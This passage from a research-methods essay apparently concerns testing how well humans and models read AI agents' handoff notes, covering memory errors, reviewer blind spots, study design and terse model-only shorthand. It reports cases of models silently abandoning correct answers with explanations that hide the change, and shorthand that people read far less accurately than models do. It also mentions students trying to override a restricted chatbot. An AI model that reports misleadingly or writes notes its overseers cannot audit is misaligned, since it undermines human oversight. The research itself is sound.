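New evidence can also contradict a note indirectly. In one of the 400 scenarios in *STALE*, by Chao and colleagues, a user cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. In cases like this, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the fact as outdated 69% of the time when asked directly, but it rejected only 14% of requests that assumed the fact still held. Across all the tests, it scored 55.2%, the best of the nine models without added memory software. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

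Chao and colleagues found that even when LightMem, a memory system, had retrieved the newer information, it failed 99% of the requests that assumed the old fact and 79% of ordinary requests. In the invoice job, a comparable error would be a note saying that every order has a single tax rate, when a newer data file contains orders with two.

Models also give up correct conclusions without mentioning it. Roy and colleagues had four Claude models answer 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding appeared as a radiologist's statement, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The two versions also differed in format and in whether the model had to request the finding, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference.

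The researchers sorted the abandoned answers into 11 groups by model and condition. In ten of the groups, no explanation mentioned a conflict with the finding, and in the other, 2 of 13 did. Some explanations described details of the image that contradicted what the same model had written earlier. Someone who read only the final explanation would usually have had no sign that the model had changed its mind. The study is small, but it is a good reason to measure whether readers flag an error unprompted separately from whether they act on it.

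A false statement can also seem confirmed because it appears twice. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that falsehoods could enter a shared memory and reach a later agent's answer when the system relied on agreement between sources, even if one source was an exact copy of the other. Agents create such copies when they pass notes along a chain. In Liu's games, they often repeated a predecessor's mistake. The experimenter should check whether a planted error also appears in an older progress log or a code comment.

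### How well people catch errors in AI-written text

Most of the human evidence comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is encouraging, but clinicians reviewing notes about their own patients already know much of what the notes should contain, unlike someone taking over an agent's work. The figure also doesn't include how many correct statements the reviewers questioned, so it can't be used to calculate d′.

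Both that review and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* warn that missing information is harder to detect than false information. The second recommends giving physicians access to the source data so they can check a summary against it.

People can also abandon a judgment they would have made correctly alone. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

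### Whether a same-model successor shares the writer's blind spots

A same-model successor has the same training as the writer, so a mistake that seemed reasonable to one may seem reasonable to the other. If the writer misunderstands how Python rounds numbers, its successor probably does too. Planted errors are a poor test of this because the experimenter invented them, and the model might not make them itself. A better test uses the writer's own errors, which people can find by comparing its notes with the log and rerunning its checks.

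*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude shared 52.2% of their combined finds, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

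This suggests that copies of one model tend to miss the same things. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the stronger reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

A same-model reviewer can also be too suspicious. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Another copy of Gemini rejected 85% of the wrong solutions but also 35% of the right ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. The Gemini copy resembles Reader B, with a d′ of about 1.45, and gpt-oss-20b resembles Reader A, with a d′ of about 2.2. The copy caught most of its own model's errors but was worse than gpt-oss-20b at telling them from correct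 work. Here too, the reviewers may differ in ability, and Tanveer counted gpt-oss-20b's unreadable reviews, 16% of its total, as acceptances.

To separate shared blind spots from ability, two models should each review both their own work and the other's. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) did this with code:

| Writer | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 fixed, 3 broken | 3 fixed, 13 broken |
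| GPT-5.5 | 26 fixed, 5 broken | 21 fixed, 6 broken |

The results show no clear sign of shared blind spots when a model checks its own programs. Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's failed programs than GPT-5.5 did (bottom row), which could mean that GPT-5.5 overlooks its own mistakes. But on Claude's programs, GPT-5.5 fixed no more than Claude did and broke ten more. Fixes minus breakages total 11 for the two cross-model pairs and 15 for the two same-model pairs. Fixing a program also takes more than noticing that it is wrong, so these counts measure noticing only indirectly.

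For handoff records, models A and B would each write notes, and both would review all of them. If d′(A, B) is A's sensitivity to the errors in B's notes, the blind-spot effect is:

½ × [d′(A, B) + d′(B, A) − d′(A, A) − d′(B, B)]

Each model is the reader once and the writer once in both the cross-model pairs and the same-model pairs. A stronger reader, or a writer whose errors are easier to spot, raises the detection rate equally in both sets without changing the difference between them. If the cross-model rate is higher, the models are better at catching each other's errors than their own.

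Planted errors are useful as a control. If the effect comes from shared blind spots, it should be clear for the models' own errors and much smaller for planted errors, which neither model made.

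## Running the test with human readers

The human row of the grid needs more planning than the two model rows because people remember what they have read, get tired and differ widely in what they know. An experimenter can give a model the same record a hundred times, and each run starts with no memory of the earlier ones.

### Choosing the people

The experimenter first has to decide what kind of person the note should serve. The programmer who wrote the invoice code and an inspector who has never seen it would learn very different things from the same note, so an average of their results would not accurately describe either reader.

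| Reader | What they know beforehand | Main task | Suitable tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | The project, but not what the agent did | Resume the work | Their usual editor and the tests, for about two hours |
| Newcomer | Programming, but not this project | Resume the work or answer questions | The same, with extra time to explore the files |
| Auditor | What could go wrong, but perhaps not how to program | Find errors | The original request and the files, for about half an hour |

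The claim that text memory is easy to inspect is mainly about auditors. Good results with colleagues wouldn't support it, because colleagues can fill gaps in a note from their own knowledge. A colleague who already knows that accounting relies on legacy_export may never notice that the note doesn't explain this.

Experimenters need to measure readers' expertise. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave students 12 multiple-choice questions about web programming before having them build a small web game with AI help. Students who did better on this quiz also understood their finished code better, whichever AI tool they had used. Experimenters can also recruit readers at two levels of expertise. In *Influence of learner knowledge and case complexity on handover accuracy*, Young, van Dijk and colleagues (2016) compared second-year and sixth-year medical students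 on cases with and without a clear diagnosis. The same design would show whether expertise matters more for difficult records.

Experimenters can use pilot runs to set the time limit. Balepur and colleagues allowed 50 minutes for the game, based on how long three PhD students took. An experimenter can keep the limit secret from models, but people need to know how long a session lasts and will pace themselves, so the experimenter should tell them all the same limit.

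Some readers may need training in the notation. Someone who reads agents' notes every day learns that "susp" marks a suspicion, while an auditor on a first visit has to guess. Testing untrained readers shows what an ordinary inspector gets out of the record, while testing trained readers shows whether people can learn to read such notes. Practice on records from other jobs teaches the abbreviations without giving away facts about the job being tested. If people get a glossary, the models should get it too, so that all readers have the same text.

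The hardest choice is whether people may use an AI assistant. Many programmers would use one at work, but it can interpret the note for them. If it runs on the writer's model, the human score partly measures how well that model understands its own notes. A ban is hard to enforce, so Balepur and colleagues instead gave students a chatbot that explained syntax but couldn't see their code, and five students still tried to persuade it to ignore its restrictions. A three-reader test could offer a similar chatbot and log every request to see whether anyone pasted in the note. People with a full assistant are also worth testing, but as a separate kind of reader.

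### Why each person reads only one version

A person who reads the terse invoice record and then the full one will do better the second time, even if both are equally clear, because they remember what they learned the first time. For example, someone who has learned that legacy_export belongs to the accounting department will no longer be puzzled by "frozen (acct)". The no-record baseline has the same problem, because anyone who has done the job without notes already knows the files.

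The solution is to use several jobs and rotate the versions across people:

| Group | Invoice job | Parcel-tracking page | Booking calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record | Terse record | Full record |
| 2 | Terse record | Full record | No record |
| 3 | Full record | No record | Terse record |

Each participant does all three jobs, one under each condition. Across the three groups, every job appears in every condition, so neither an easy job nor a strong group can favor one condition. The order of the jobs should also vary, because people improve with practice and then tire. Three jobs have six possible orders, which makes 18 combinations with the three groups, so the number of participants should be a multiple of 18.

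In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) used a similar method with 169 medical residents and students. Each participant heard recorded handoffs about three patients. The researchers recorded each handoff twice, once with disparaging remarks about the patient or family and once in neutral language. They randomized which version of each handoff a participant heard and the order of the patients, which gave 2³ × 3! = 48 variants of each survey. The recall question about a patient was the same for both versions.

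Participants answered 88% of the questions correctly after the disparaging versions and 92% after the neutral ones, a difference that chance could explain. For handoffs that blamed the patient or a parent, the figures were 77% and 93% (p = 0.005). Tone may not fully explain this larger gap. In one of these handoffs, the neutral version replaced "You can let her eat if she's bugging you" with a plain instruction to order a diet, which may have been a clearer answer to the recall question about whether she could eat. An experimenter who rewrites a record should therefore have someone else check that both versions contain the answer to every question.

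Participants can learn the writer's habits as they read, and rotation doesn't undo this. By the third job, a participant may have worked out several abbreviations, while a model starts every run without that practice. The first record each person reads therefore gives the fairest comparison with a model.

If participants are scarce, one person can resume one job, answer questions about a second and look for errors in the notes for a third. The search for errors should come last, because it would make the person suspicious of any notes they read afterward.

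### Making the tasks comparable

For the resuming task, people and models can start from the same frozen state and face the same hidden tests. Only the measures of effort have to change:

| Measure for a model | Measure for a person |
|---|---|
| Steps | Files opened, commands run and edits made |
| Tokens | Minutes spent, including reading the record |
| Runs that reach the step limit | People who give up or run out of time |

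The results should include people who give up, with their time recorded as "at least 90 minutes", for example. Leaving them out would make a confusing handoff note look efficient, because the results would cover only the people who managed to use it.

Minutes and tokens have no exchange rate, so each reader's effort needs comparing with the no-record baseline for the same kind of reader:

saving = 1 − (effort with the record ÷ effort without it)

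If people need a median of 60 minutes without the invoice record and 42 with it, they save 30%. A model that goes from 100 steps to 60 saves 40%. These percentages have no units, but they still depend on the choice of measure.

The number of actions people take can fall while the time they spend rises. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), people passed on messages about video games. Later players needed fewer key-presses to win a level, but the median session grew from 47 minutes to 57. They also played more levels and had longer messages to read, so the two results are compatible, but counting only key-presses would have shown just the improvement.

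Logging what human readers open is the closest equivalent to recording a model's lookups. *Use of simulated physician handoffs to study cross-cover chart biopsy* (Kendall, 2013) tracked how physicians moved through electronic patient records after a simulated handoff. Their routes varied greatly, but were more alike when a simulated interruption prompted the search. A three-reader test could copy this by sending every reader the same request partway through, such as a question from accounting about why one invoice is still a cent too high.

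Participants shouldn't explain their thoughts aloud while they are being timed. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) asked 19 developers to think aloud as they worked with a coding agent, and therefore did not analyze how long the developers' activities took. Interviewing participants afterward can reveal what confused them without slowing them down.

For the question task, people should be able to see the record while they answer. A model has the record in its prompt, so hiding it from people would test their memory rather than their reading. For the error task, each person's result should be compared with a single model run, since a majority verdict like the one in Dai and colleagues' experiment probably overstates how well one person does.

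Attention checks have a similar effect. They remove participants who click through without reading, but real reviewers sometimes skim too. The experimenter should set the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded people.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

(Im)Paired Programming tested whether people understand software that an AI agent has written for them. Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 computer science students from two US colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks, leaving 54. The students built a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

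Students were randomly assigned to one of two AI tools. One group had a GPT-4.1 agent that edited the code directly. The other had the restricted chatbot, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt short generic examples. Neither group was told that a test of understanding would follow.

After submitting the game, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colored symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this second task, and only 16% said afterward that they had expected it.

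The agent group finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but did worse on the questions:

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it were changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four rows, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group 84%. The largest gap is on recognizing one's own code, where guessing would give 50%. People tend to recognize what they typed, and a successor rarely needs to do this. The gap on knowing what the code is for matters more for handoffs. The groups did equally well on predicting the effect of a change.

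In the second task, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues estimated that the agent group's better starting code raised its score by about 18 points, while its weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. These estimates rest on correlations, because the researchers couldn't assign students a level of comprehension. A three-reader test avoids part of this problem because all readers start from the same files, so better starting code can't offset weaker understanding.

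Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. The groups had only seven and six people, and those who approved file by file had also done better on the opening quiz. Students' ratings of their own understanding explained only about a third of the variation in their scores, so asking people whether a record is clear can't replace testing them on it.

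Like someone taking over from an agent, these students had to explain and extend code they hadn't written. They had also set the agent's tasks, watched the program take shape and tried it out, which should have given them an advantage over a person who has only a note. But they didn't know they would be asked questions, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone taking over a job.

The agent's summaries of each change, at most two sentences long, were the nearest thing to a handoff record. Every student in the agent group received them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. It does show that people can have the code, a list of changes and a plain-English summary and still misunderstand what the code is for. That weakens the assumption that readable text is enough for oversight.

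Even with 54 people, the interval for the second task was 40 percentage points wide, so a test with a dozen human readers could detect only very large differences in success.

### Messages passed along chains of players

The experiment by Tessler and colleagues comes closer to a real handoff, because the recipients had no part in the earlier work. They recruited 80 people online and put them in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, then wrote a message about each game for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Part of the players' pay depended on how well the next player did.

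The first players, who had no message, completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before. The number of key-presses needed to win a level fell by about 3.9 per generation, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.3. Notes written by strangers therefore helped people complete more levels and use fewer key-presses to win each one.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains and the solo players reached the same highest level after roughly the same number of lives. The comparison is only approximate because the solo players came from an earlier experiment with different pay, and they resumed at the level where they had died instead of restarting from the first. Still, the result differs from that of Liu's text games, in which chains of models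 did worse than single agents that had their full history.

The editable message may be one reason the human chains did so well. Some players failed a game's first level right after their predecessor had finished the whole game, but the next player often mastered the game. The advice survived because players who did badly tended to edit the message less. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because asking Liu's models to revise the previous note made little difference.

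Players also did better when the message they received had more concrete statements about how the game worked or what to do. Once the researchers accounted for the number of these statements, the message's length had no detectable effect. This is a correlation, and it relies on a language model that sorted the sentences into types with about 79% accuracy, but it is a good reason to count the facts in a record as well as its words.

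The players wrote their messages for other people, and nobody planted errors in the messages or asked the players questions about them, so the experiment covers only the resuming task, and only with human writers. Differences in keyboard skill also caused large differences in the players' results. An experimenter could test much of what is missing by having people play Liu's games using the notes that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in them. Keyboard skill would matter less there because the games accept short text commands.

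### What doctors retain after a handoff

Hospitals have studied handoffs for much longer than AI researchers have, but usually spoken ones. *Improving handoff by deliberate cognitive processing* (van Heesch, Frenkel and Kollen, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which some pediatric residents were asked to make a contingency plan for each patient during the handoff. Five hours later, they understood the patients' problems better than residents who weren't asked to. The way people take in a handoff can therefore change what they get out of the same information. It would be worth adding a separate condition in which readers are asked to plan their next steps before starting.

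*ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* measured how many key items physicians remembered 15 minutes after a handover from an ambulance crew. The average rose from 7.60 to 8.85 by the end of the trial, after the crews had adopted a structured format. The trial had no randomized comparison group, so something else could have caused the improvement. Physicians also tended to remember more when the crew had told them more, so a recall score reflects both the quality of the handover and the listener's memory.

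Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analyzed a simulation that tested more than recall. Thirty physicians in Geneva each received a standard handoff of four patients. With the patient records available, they then answered four calls from a nurse before handing six patients over to a colleague. On average they passed on only 52% of what three senior doctors considered essential, with individual figures from 16% to 68%. Supervisors, who had 6.5 more years of experience on average, did no better than residents. This is another argument for a short quiz, since job titles may be a poor guide to how well someone will handle a handoff.

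An earlier analysis of the same simulation shows how much such results depend on the scoring. *A Simulation Study on Handoffs and Cross-coverage* (Blondon, 2017) counted only 42 errors, 28 of them omissions, but by the senior doctors' list, almost half of the essential information was missing.

All the Geneva physicians asked questions while they received the first handoff. A reader of an agent's notes can't do that if the session that wrote them is gone. Results from spoken handoffs may therefore overestimate how well written ones work, although people can reread a written note.

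### Whether a model can stand in for the human reader

Replacing human readers with a model would make the test faster and less expensive, but the model may guess differently from a person at what an unexplained phrase like "frozen (acct)" means. Models are already good at the related job of grading. In (Im)Paired Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the students' programs almost exactly as one of the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.96. But a grader only has to check work against criteria it already has, while a reader has to work out what the note means.

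Some averages for models and people are similar. In Dai and colleagues' test with altered logs, DeepSeek was about as sensitive as the human majority, but Claude was much more sensitive. Whether a model looked like an accurate stand-in for human readers would therefore have depended on which model was used.

One model can't reliably stand in for another, let alone for a human reader. In *VibeMemBench*, the lessons that greatly helped one model did almost nothing for five others. Prompting a model to act as a newcomer doesn't remove what it knows about Python, and it doesn't show when a real newcomer would lose patience and start again from the files.

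An experimenter can check a proposed stand-in by giving it and a group of people the same questions about the same records, as *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* did with condensed texts. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose the model and the majority of people each answer 28 of 40 questions correctly:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 20 | 8 |
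| Model wrong | 8 | 4 |

The model and the human readers agree on 24 questions, but two unrelated readers with these scores would agree on about 23 by chance. The model matches the human average but can't usefully predict which questions people will find hard. A model that passes this check for newcomers would still need to be checked again for auditors, or for notes by a different writer.

Even a model that fails the check can be used to rehearse the test. A trial run with it can expose questions with two defensible answers, missing files and faulty scoring before anyone pays a participant. If several models can't work out an abbreviation, newcomers will probably struggle with it too, though a colleague from the same workplace might understand it at once.

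## Testing whether terse notes suit models better than people

Suppose a same-model successor correctly answers 17 of 20 questions about the terse invoice record and a human newcomer answers nine. Both read the same text, but the newcomer may not have understood "susp tax per line not per order". If so, much of the gap comes from the record's style, and adding facts to it won't help much.

Terse notes don't always suit models better than people, and they can suit people better than full sentences do. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats brevity as part of legibility in reasoning, because wordy reasoning hampers weaker models that check it and tires human readers.

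Models also differ in how much they benefit from shorter text. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, tested 20 models on the same 500 questions, both with ten full paragraphs of source text and with a short extract that was identical for every model. The model that did worst with the full paragraphs gained 23.8 percentage points from the extract, while the one that did best lost 0.2. The gap between them shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8. The extract also left out irrelevant paragraphs, so this change isn't purely an effect of style. A different method of shortening the same paragraphs preserved 83.6% of the gap, so the effect depends heavily on which shortened text the models receive.

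### Text written only for models

*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, from June 2026, has the most direct comparison of people and a model on very terse text. The researchers call their compressed style BabelTele. They produced it with a short prompt in which they named the audience as "another equally intelligent LLM" rather than a human. They told the model to pick the densest words from any language, replace conjunctions and long sentences with symbols or emoji, and keep every detail. They also asked for text that any language model could understand without a codebook.

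One compressed court judgment contains the line "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab". It means that Δ1, a property developer, shares other people's liability because it let them use its business qualifications. The compressed text introduces Δ1 near the top, but gives the developer's name in Chinese.

The researchers took ten long passages from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension tests, each with three four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed each passage into BabelTele and summarized it in ordinary English. Paid university students answered questions about either the original passages or the BabelTele versions, and Gemini answered the same questions.

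| Measure | Original | Summary | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that a readability formula counts as difficult | 36% | 56% | 80% |
| Perplexity for Llama-3-8B | 9.6 | 11.3 | 176.6 |
| Students' correct answers | 56.1% | Not reported | 35.8% |
| Gemini's correct answers | 90.0% | Not reported | 98.7% |

The accuracy figures come from a summary of *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* in the newsletter ArXivIQ, because the paper gives them only in a chart. They may be slightly off. One is an average of 98.7%, which isn't possible for thirty questions answered three times. The nearest possible score is 89 out of 90, or 98.9%.

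Guessing would give 25%, so the students' lead over guessing fell from about 31 points to 11. They also rated the compressed passages as more difficult. Gemini's high score suggests that the compressed passages still contained most of the answers, so the students probably lost accuracy because of the style. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next piece of a text. Gemini did well on text that had very high perplexity for other models, so high perplexity doesn't show that a model can't use a note.

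The comparison has several weaknesses. The paper doesn't state how many students took part or which languages they could read, although the compressed text mixes languages. Without students' results for the summaries, nobody can tell how much of their difficulty came from the notation and how much from the shortening. Gemini may have answered some questions without needing the passage, because QuALITY has been public since 2022 and could be in its training data.

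Gemini was also a same-model reader, since it read its own compressed text. Its improvement from 90.0% to 98.7% was probably luck. In a larger test of 214 QuALITY questions, its accuracy fell from 97.2% with the original passages to 88.3% with its own BabelTele.

### Which models can read which compressed text

In that larger test, six models compressed the passages, and the same six answered questions about every version. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, and the column headings after "Original" show which model compressed the text.

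| Reader | Original | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
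| Kimi | 93.0 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| Average | 94.7 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 78.0 | 72.1 |

Accuracy depended more on who wrote the text than on who read it. Average accuracy ranged from 72.1% with Kimi's text to 92.1% with GPT-5.4's, while the readers' averages across all compressed versions ranged only from about 80% to 88%. Qwen answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with GPT-5.4's text but only 74.3% with its own.

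Models showed no general advantage in reading their own shorthand. They averaged 82.8% on their own text and 83.2% on text by the other five. Both averages weight each model equally as a writer and as a reader, so differences in ability can't explain the result. This is evidence against the idea that a same-model successor benefits from sharing the writer's habits of abbreviation. It isn't conclusive for handoff notes, because the BabelTele prompt asked for text that any model could understand, and agents writing ordinary notes aren't asked to do that.

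GPT-5.4's text may have worked well partly because it was longer. On 180 documents from another benchmark, LongBench v2, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini removed more than 95%, so GPT-5.4 kept at least five times as much. The other models removed 80% to 90%. The researchers don't report these figures for the QuALITY passages, so we can't tell from the table whether GPT-5.4's text was clearer or only longer. Length is unlikely to explain everything. If the models shortened the QuALITY passages about as much as the LongBench v2 documents, Gemini's text was the shortest, yet readers did better with it than with Qwen's or Kimi's.

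An experimenter can avoid this problem by collecting records of several lengths from each writer and comparing those of about equal length. The researchers did something similar when they compared BabelTele with ordinary summaries, and BabelTele generally preserved more accuracy under strong compression. In a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 62.5% of questions correctly with BabelTele and 61.1% with summaries of about the same number of tokens, compared with 64.8% with the uncompressed conversations. A terse style can therefore save space for a model with little loss of accuracy, which is a good reason not to ban it from agents' notes without testing.

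### How much terseness a model tolerates

Weaker models often lose more from terse text. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite documents in a compact notation with about 40 symbols and one fact per line. On questions about fine details, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 96.5%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93.8% to 84.3%. The gap between them doubled from about 6 points to 12.

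But more capable models don't reliably tolerate terse notes better. When five Qwen models read BabelTele written by Gemini, their accuracy fell by about 11 to 15 points, and the loss didn't shrink steadily with model size. The model with 27 billion parameters lost about 11 points, and one with 397 billion lost 14. The experimenter therefore has to measure each reader's tolerance directly.

The method of shortening matters too. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) shortened test questions by removing words according to their part of speech. Across three models and three sets of questions, average accuracy was 53% with telegraphic text and 22% when only keywords remained. Deleting words can remove meaning as well as style, so it is better to have a model or a person rewrite a record tersely than to just delete the small words.

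### Reading effort

A reader may answer correctly but need much more effort to do so. For models that reason before they answer, one measure is the number of reasoning tokens. In the BabelTele test with 214 questions, all 36 combinations of reader and compressed text used more reasoning tokens than the same reader used with the original. This table shows three of the seven versions:

| Reader | Original | GPT-5.4's text | Kimi's text |
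|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 473 | 773 | 2,493 |
| Gemini | 596 | 711 | 1,621 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | 65 | 213 |
| Claude | 116 | 138 | 298 |
| Qwen | 1,702 | 1,808 | 2,640 |
| Kimi | 1,068 | 1,349 | 2,931 |

Every reader used the most reasoning tokens and had its lowest accuracy with Kimi's text. The extra tokens could come from decoding the shorthand or from searching for facts that the compression had removed, so the researchers treat them only as supporting evidence. They also found that ordinary summaries often increased reasoning by as much as BabelTele did, which suggests that facts being missing or harder to find caused part of the increase.

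Shortening a text can also reduce how much a model reasons when using it. On the LongBench v2 documents, Gemini used 41% fewer reasoning tokens with Qwen's compressed text than with the originals, perhaps because it had less to sort through.

The BabelTele researchers list completion time among their measures for the students but report no results for it. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict reading times for 496 articles and a language model's rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter and had slightly lower predicted total reading times, but they used longer and rarer words and had a higher predicted time per word. These are predictions about articles, but a terse handoff record could easily show the same pattern more strongly.

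The experimenter should measure the total time a person takes to reach an answer, because reading speed alone would be misleading. The experimenter can then divide each reader's effort with the terse version by a similar reader's effort with the expanded one. If newcomers take 12 minutes with the terse invoice record and 8 with the expanded one, the ratio is 1.5. If a model uses 600 reasoning tokens with the terse record and 500 with the expanded one, its ratio is 1.2. The ratios isolate the effect of style only if both versions contain the same facts.

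### Comparing terse and expanded versions

To find out how much of a gap comes from style, the experimenter can give every reader two versions of the record:

1. Use the record the agent actually wrote as the terse version. If the agent normally writes in full sentences, a shortened version can show what terseness would do, but it can't show what people make of that agent's real notes.
2. List the facts in the record one by one, along with how certain the writer was. For example, "tests 41/43, fails = refund x2" contains two facts: 41 of 43 tests pass, and both failures concern refunds.
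3. Write the expanded version in plain sentences. Keep the facts in the same order and don't add headings or emphasis, which could help readers for other reasons.
4. Check that the facts match. Two people who know the job should compare the versions line by line, looking for facts that appear in only one of them.
5. Save both versions and give every reader exactly the same files. Panthi and Abdelfattah confirmed this with hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if someone alters it. Regenerating the text for each reader could change the facts as well as the wording.
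6. Rotate the versions so that nobody reads the same record twice.

Reading-comprehension questions can help with the fourth step. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) had people answer such questions to check whether rewritten texts kept their meaning. Even with texts written by people, participants answered only about 78% of the questions correctly. The experimenter should therefore compare scores on the two versions rather than expect a perfect score on either. The people checking should know the writer's abbreviations, or they may mistake an unfamiliar term for a missing fact.

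Some of the questions should test small details, because a shortened phrase can look equivalent when it isn't. In one of the documents that Arbuzov and colleagues compressed, a deadline of "30 calendar days" became "30D", so a reader could no longer tell whether it meant calendar or business days.

The gain from expansion is then:

gain = score with the expanded version − score with the terse version

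Suppose the invoice test gives these results:

| Reader | Terse | Expanded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model successor | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| Cross-model reader | 75% | 84% | 9 points |
| Newcomer | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The newcomers are 40 points behind the same-model successor with the terse version and 13 points behind with the expanded version, so style accounts for about 27 points of the gap. The remaining 13 points could reflect ability or knowledge of programming, and the recovered share can help interpret them.

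A difference between two gains is noisier than any single score because it combines four scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of √(4 × 5²), or 10 points. The 27-point difference would then be fairly convincing, but the 6-point difference between the two models would not.

The same-model successor also has less room to improve, at most 15 points compared with 55 for the newcomers. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that expansion removes, which is 20% for the successor (3 of 15 points) and 55% for the newcomers (30 of 55). Panthi and Abdelfattah made a similar adjustment, and their weaker readers still gained more. Harder questions would work better because they give every reader room to improve.

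The experimenter can make the same comparison for resuming the work and finding errors. Expansion won't necessarily help with all three. A reviewer might understand every sentence of the expanded record but miss a planted error by skimming, whereas they would have to read each item of the terse version slowly.

### Adding a glossary

A newcomer may have trouble with the terse record because they don't know an abbreviation, because they can't work out how the words fit together, or because they lack background that the writer took for granted. Four conditions help to separate these causes:

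| What the reader gets | What an improvement over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| Terse record | (starting point) |
| Terse record and glossary | The reader didn't know the abbreviations |
| Expanded record with the same facts | The reader couldn't work out how the words fit together |
| Expanded record and a page of project background | The reader lacked context |

Medical studies suggest that abbreviations alone can seriously hinder understanding. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial at three US hospitals. Spelling out ten common medical abbreviations raised patients' comprehension from 62% to 95%, according to *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*. That paper also cites a study in which general practitioners routinely misinterpreted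 six common abbreviations in hospital discharge summaries.

People may not look up an abbreviation they think they know, so a glossary could help less than spelling everything out. Someone who reads "acct" as "account" has no reason to check whether it means "accounting". The experimenter can log whether readers open the glossary, then ask them what particular abbreviations meant.

The glossary should define terms without explaining the job. "acct = accounting department" is a definition, but "frozen (acct) = leave unchanged because accounting relies on it" gives away the answer to a question. A single glossary compiled from many of the writer's records is best, so that the choice of entries doesn't hint at what matters in the record being tested.

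If the glossary closes most of the gap, developers can attach one to every memory file and let agents keep their shorthand. If only the expanded version helps, the agent has to write fuller sentences, or something has to expand its notes before people read them. If readers improve only with the background page, changing the style won't be enough, and an auditor would need to learn about the project before checking the notes.

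### When expansion changes the record

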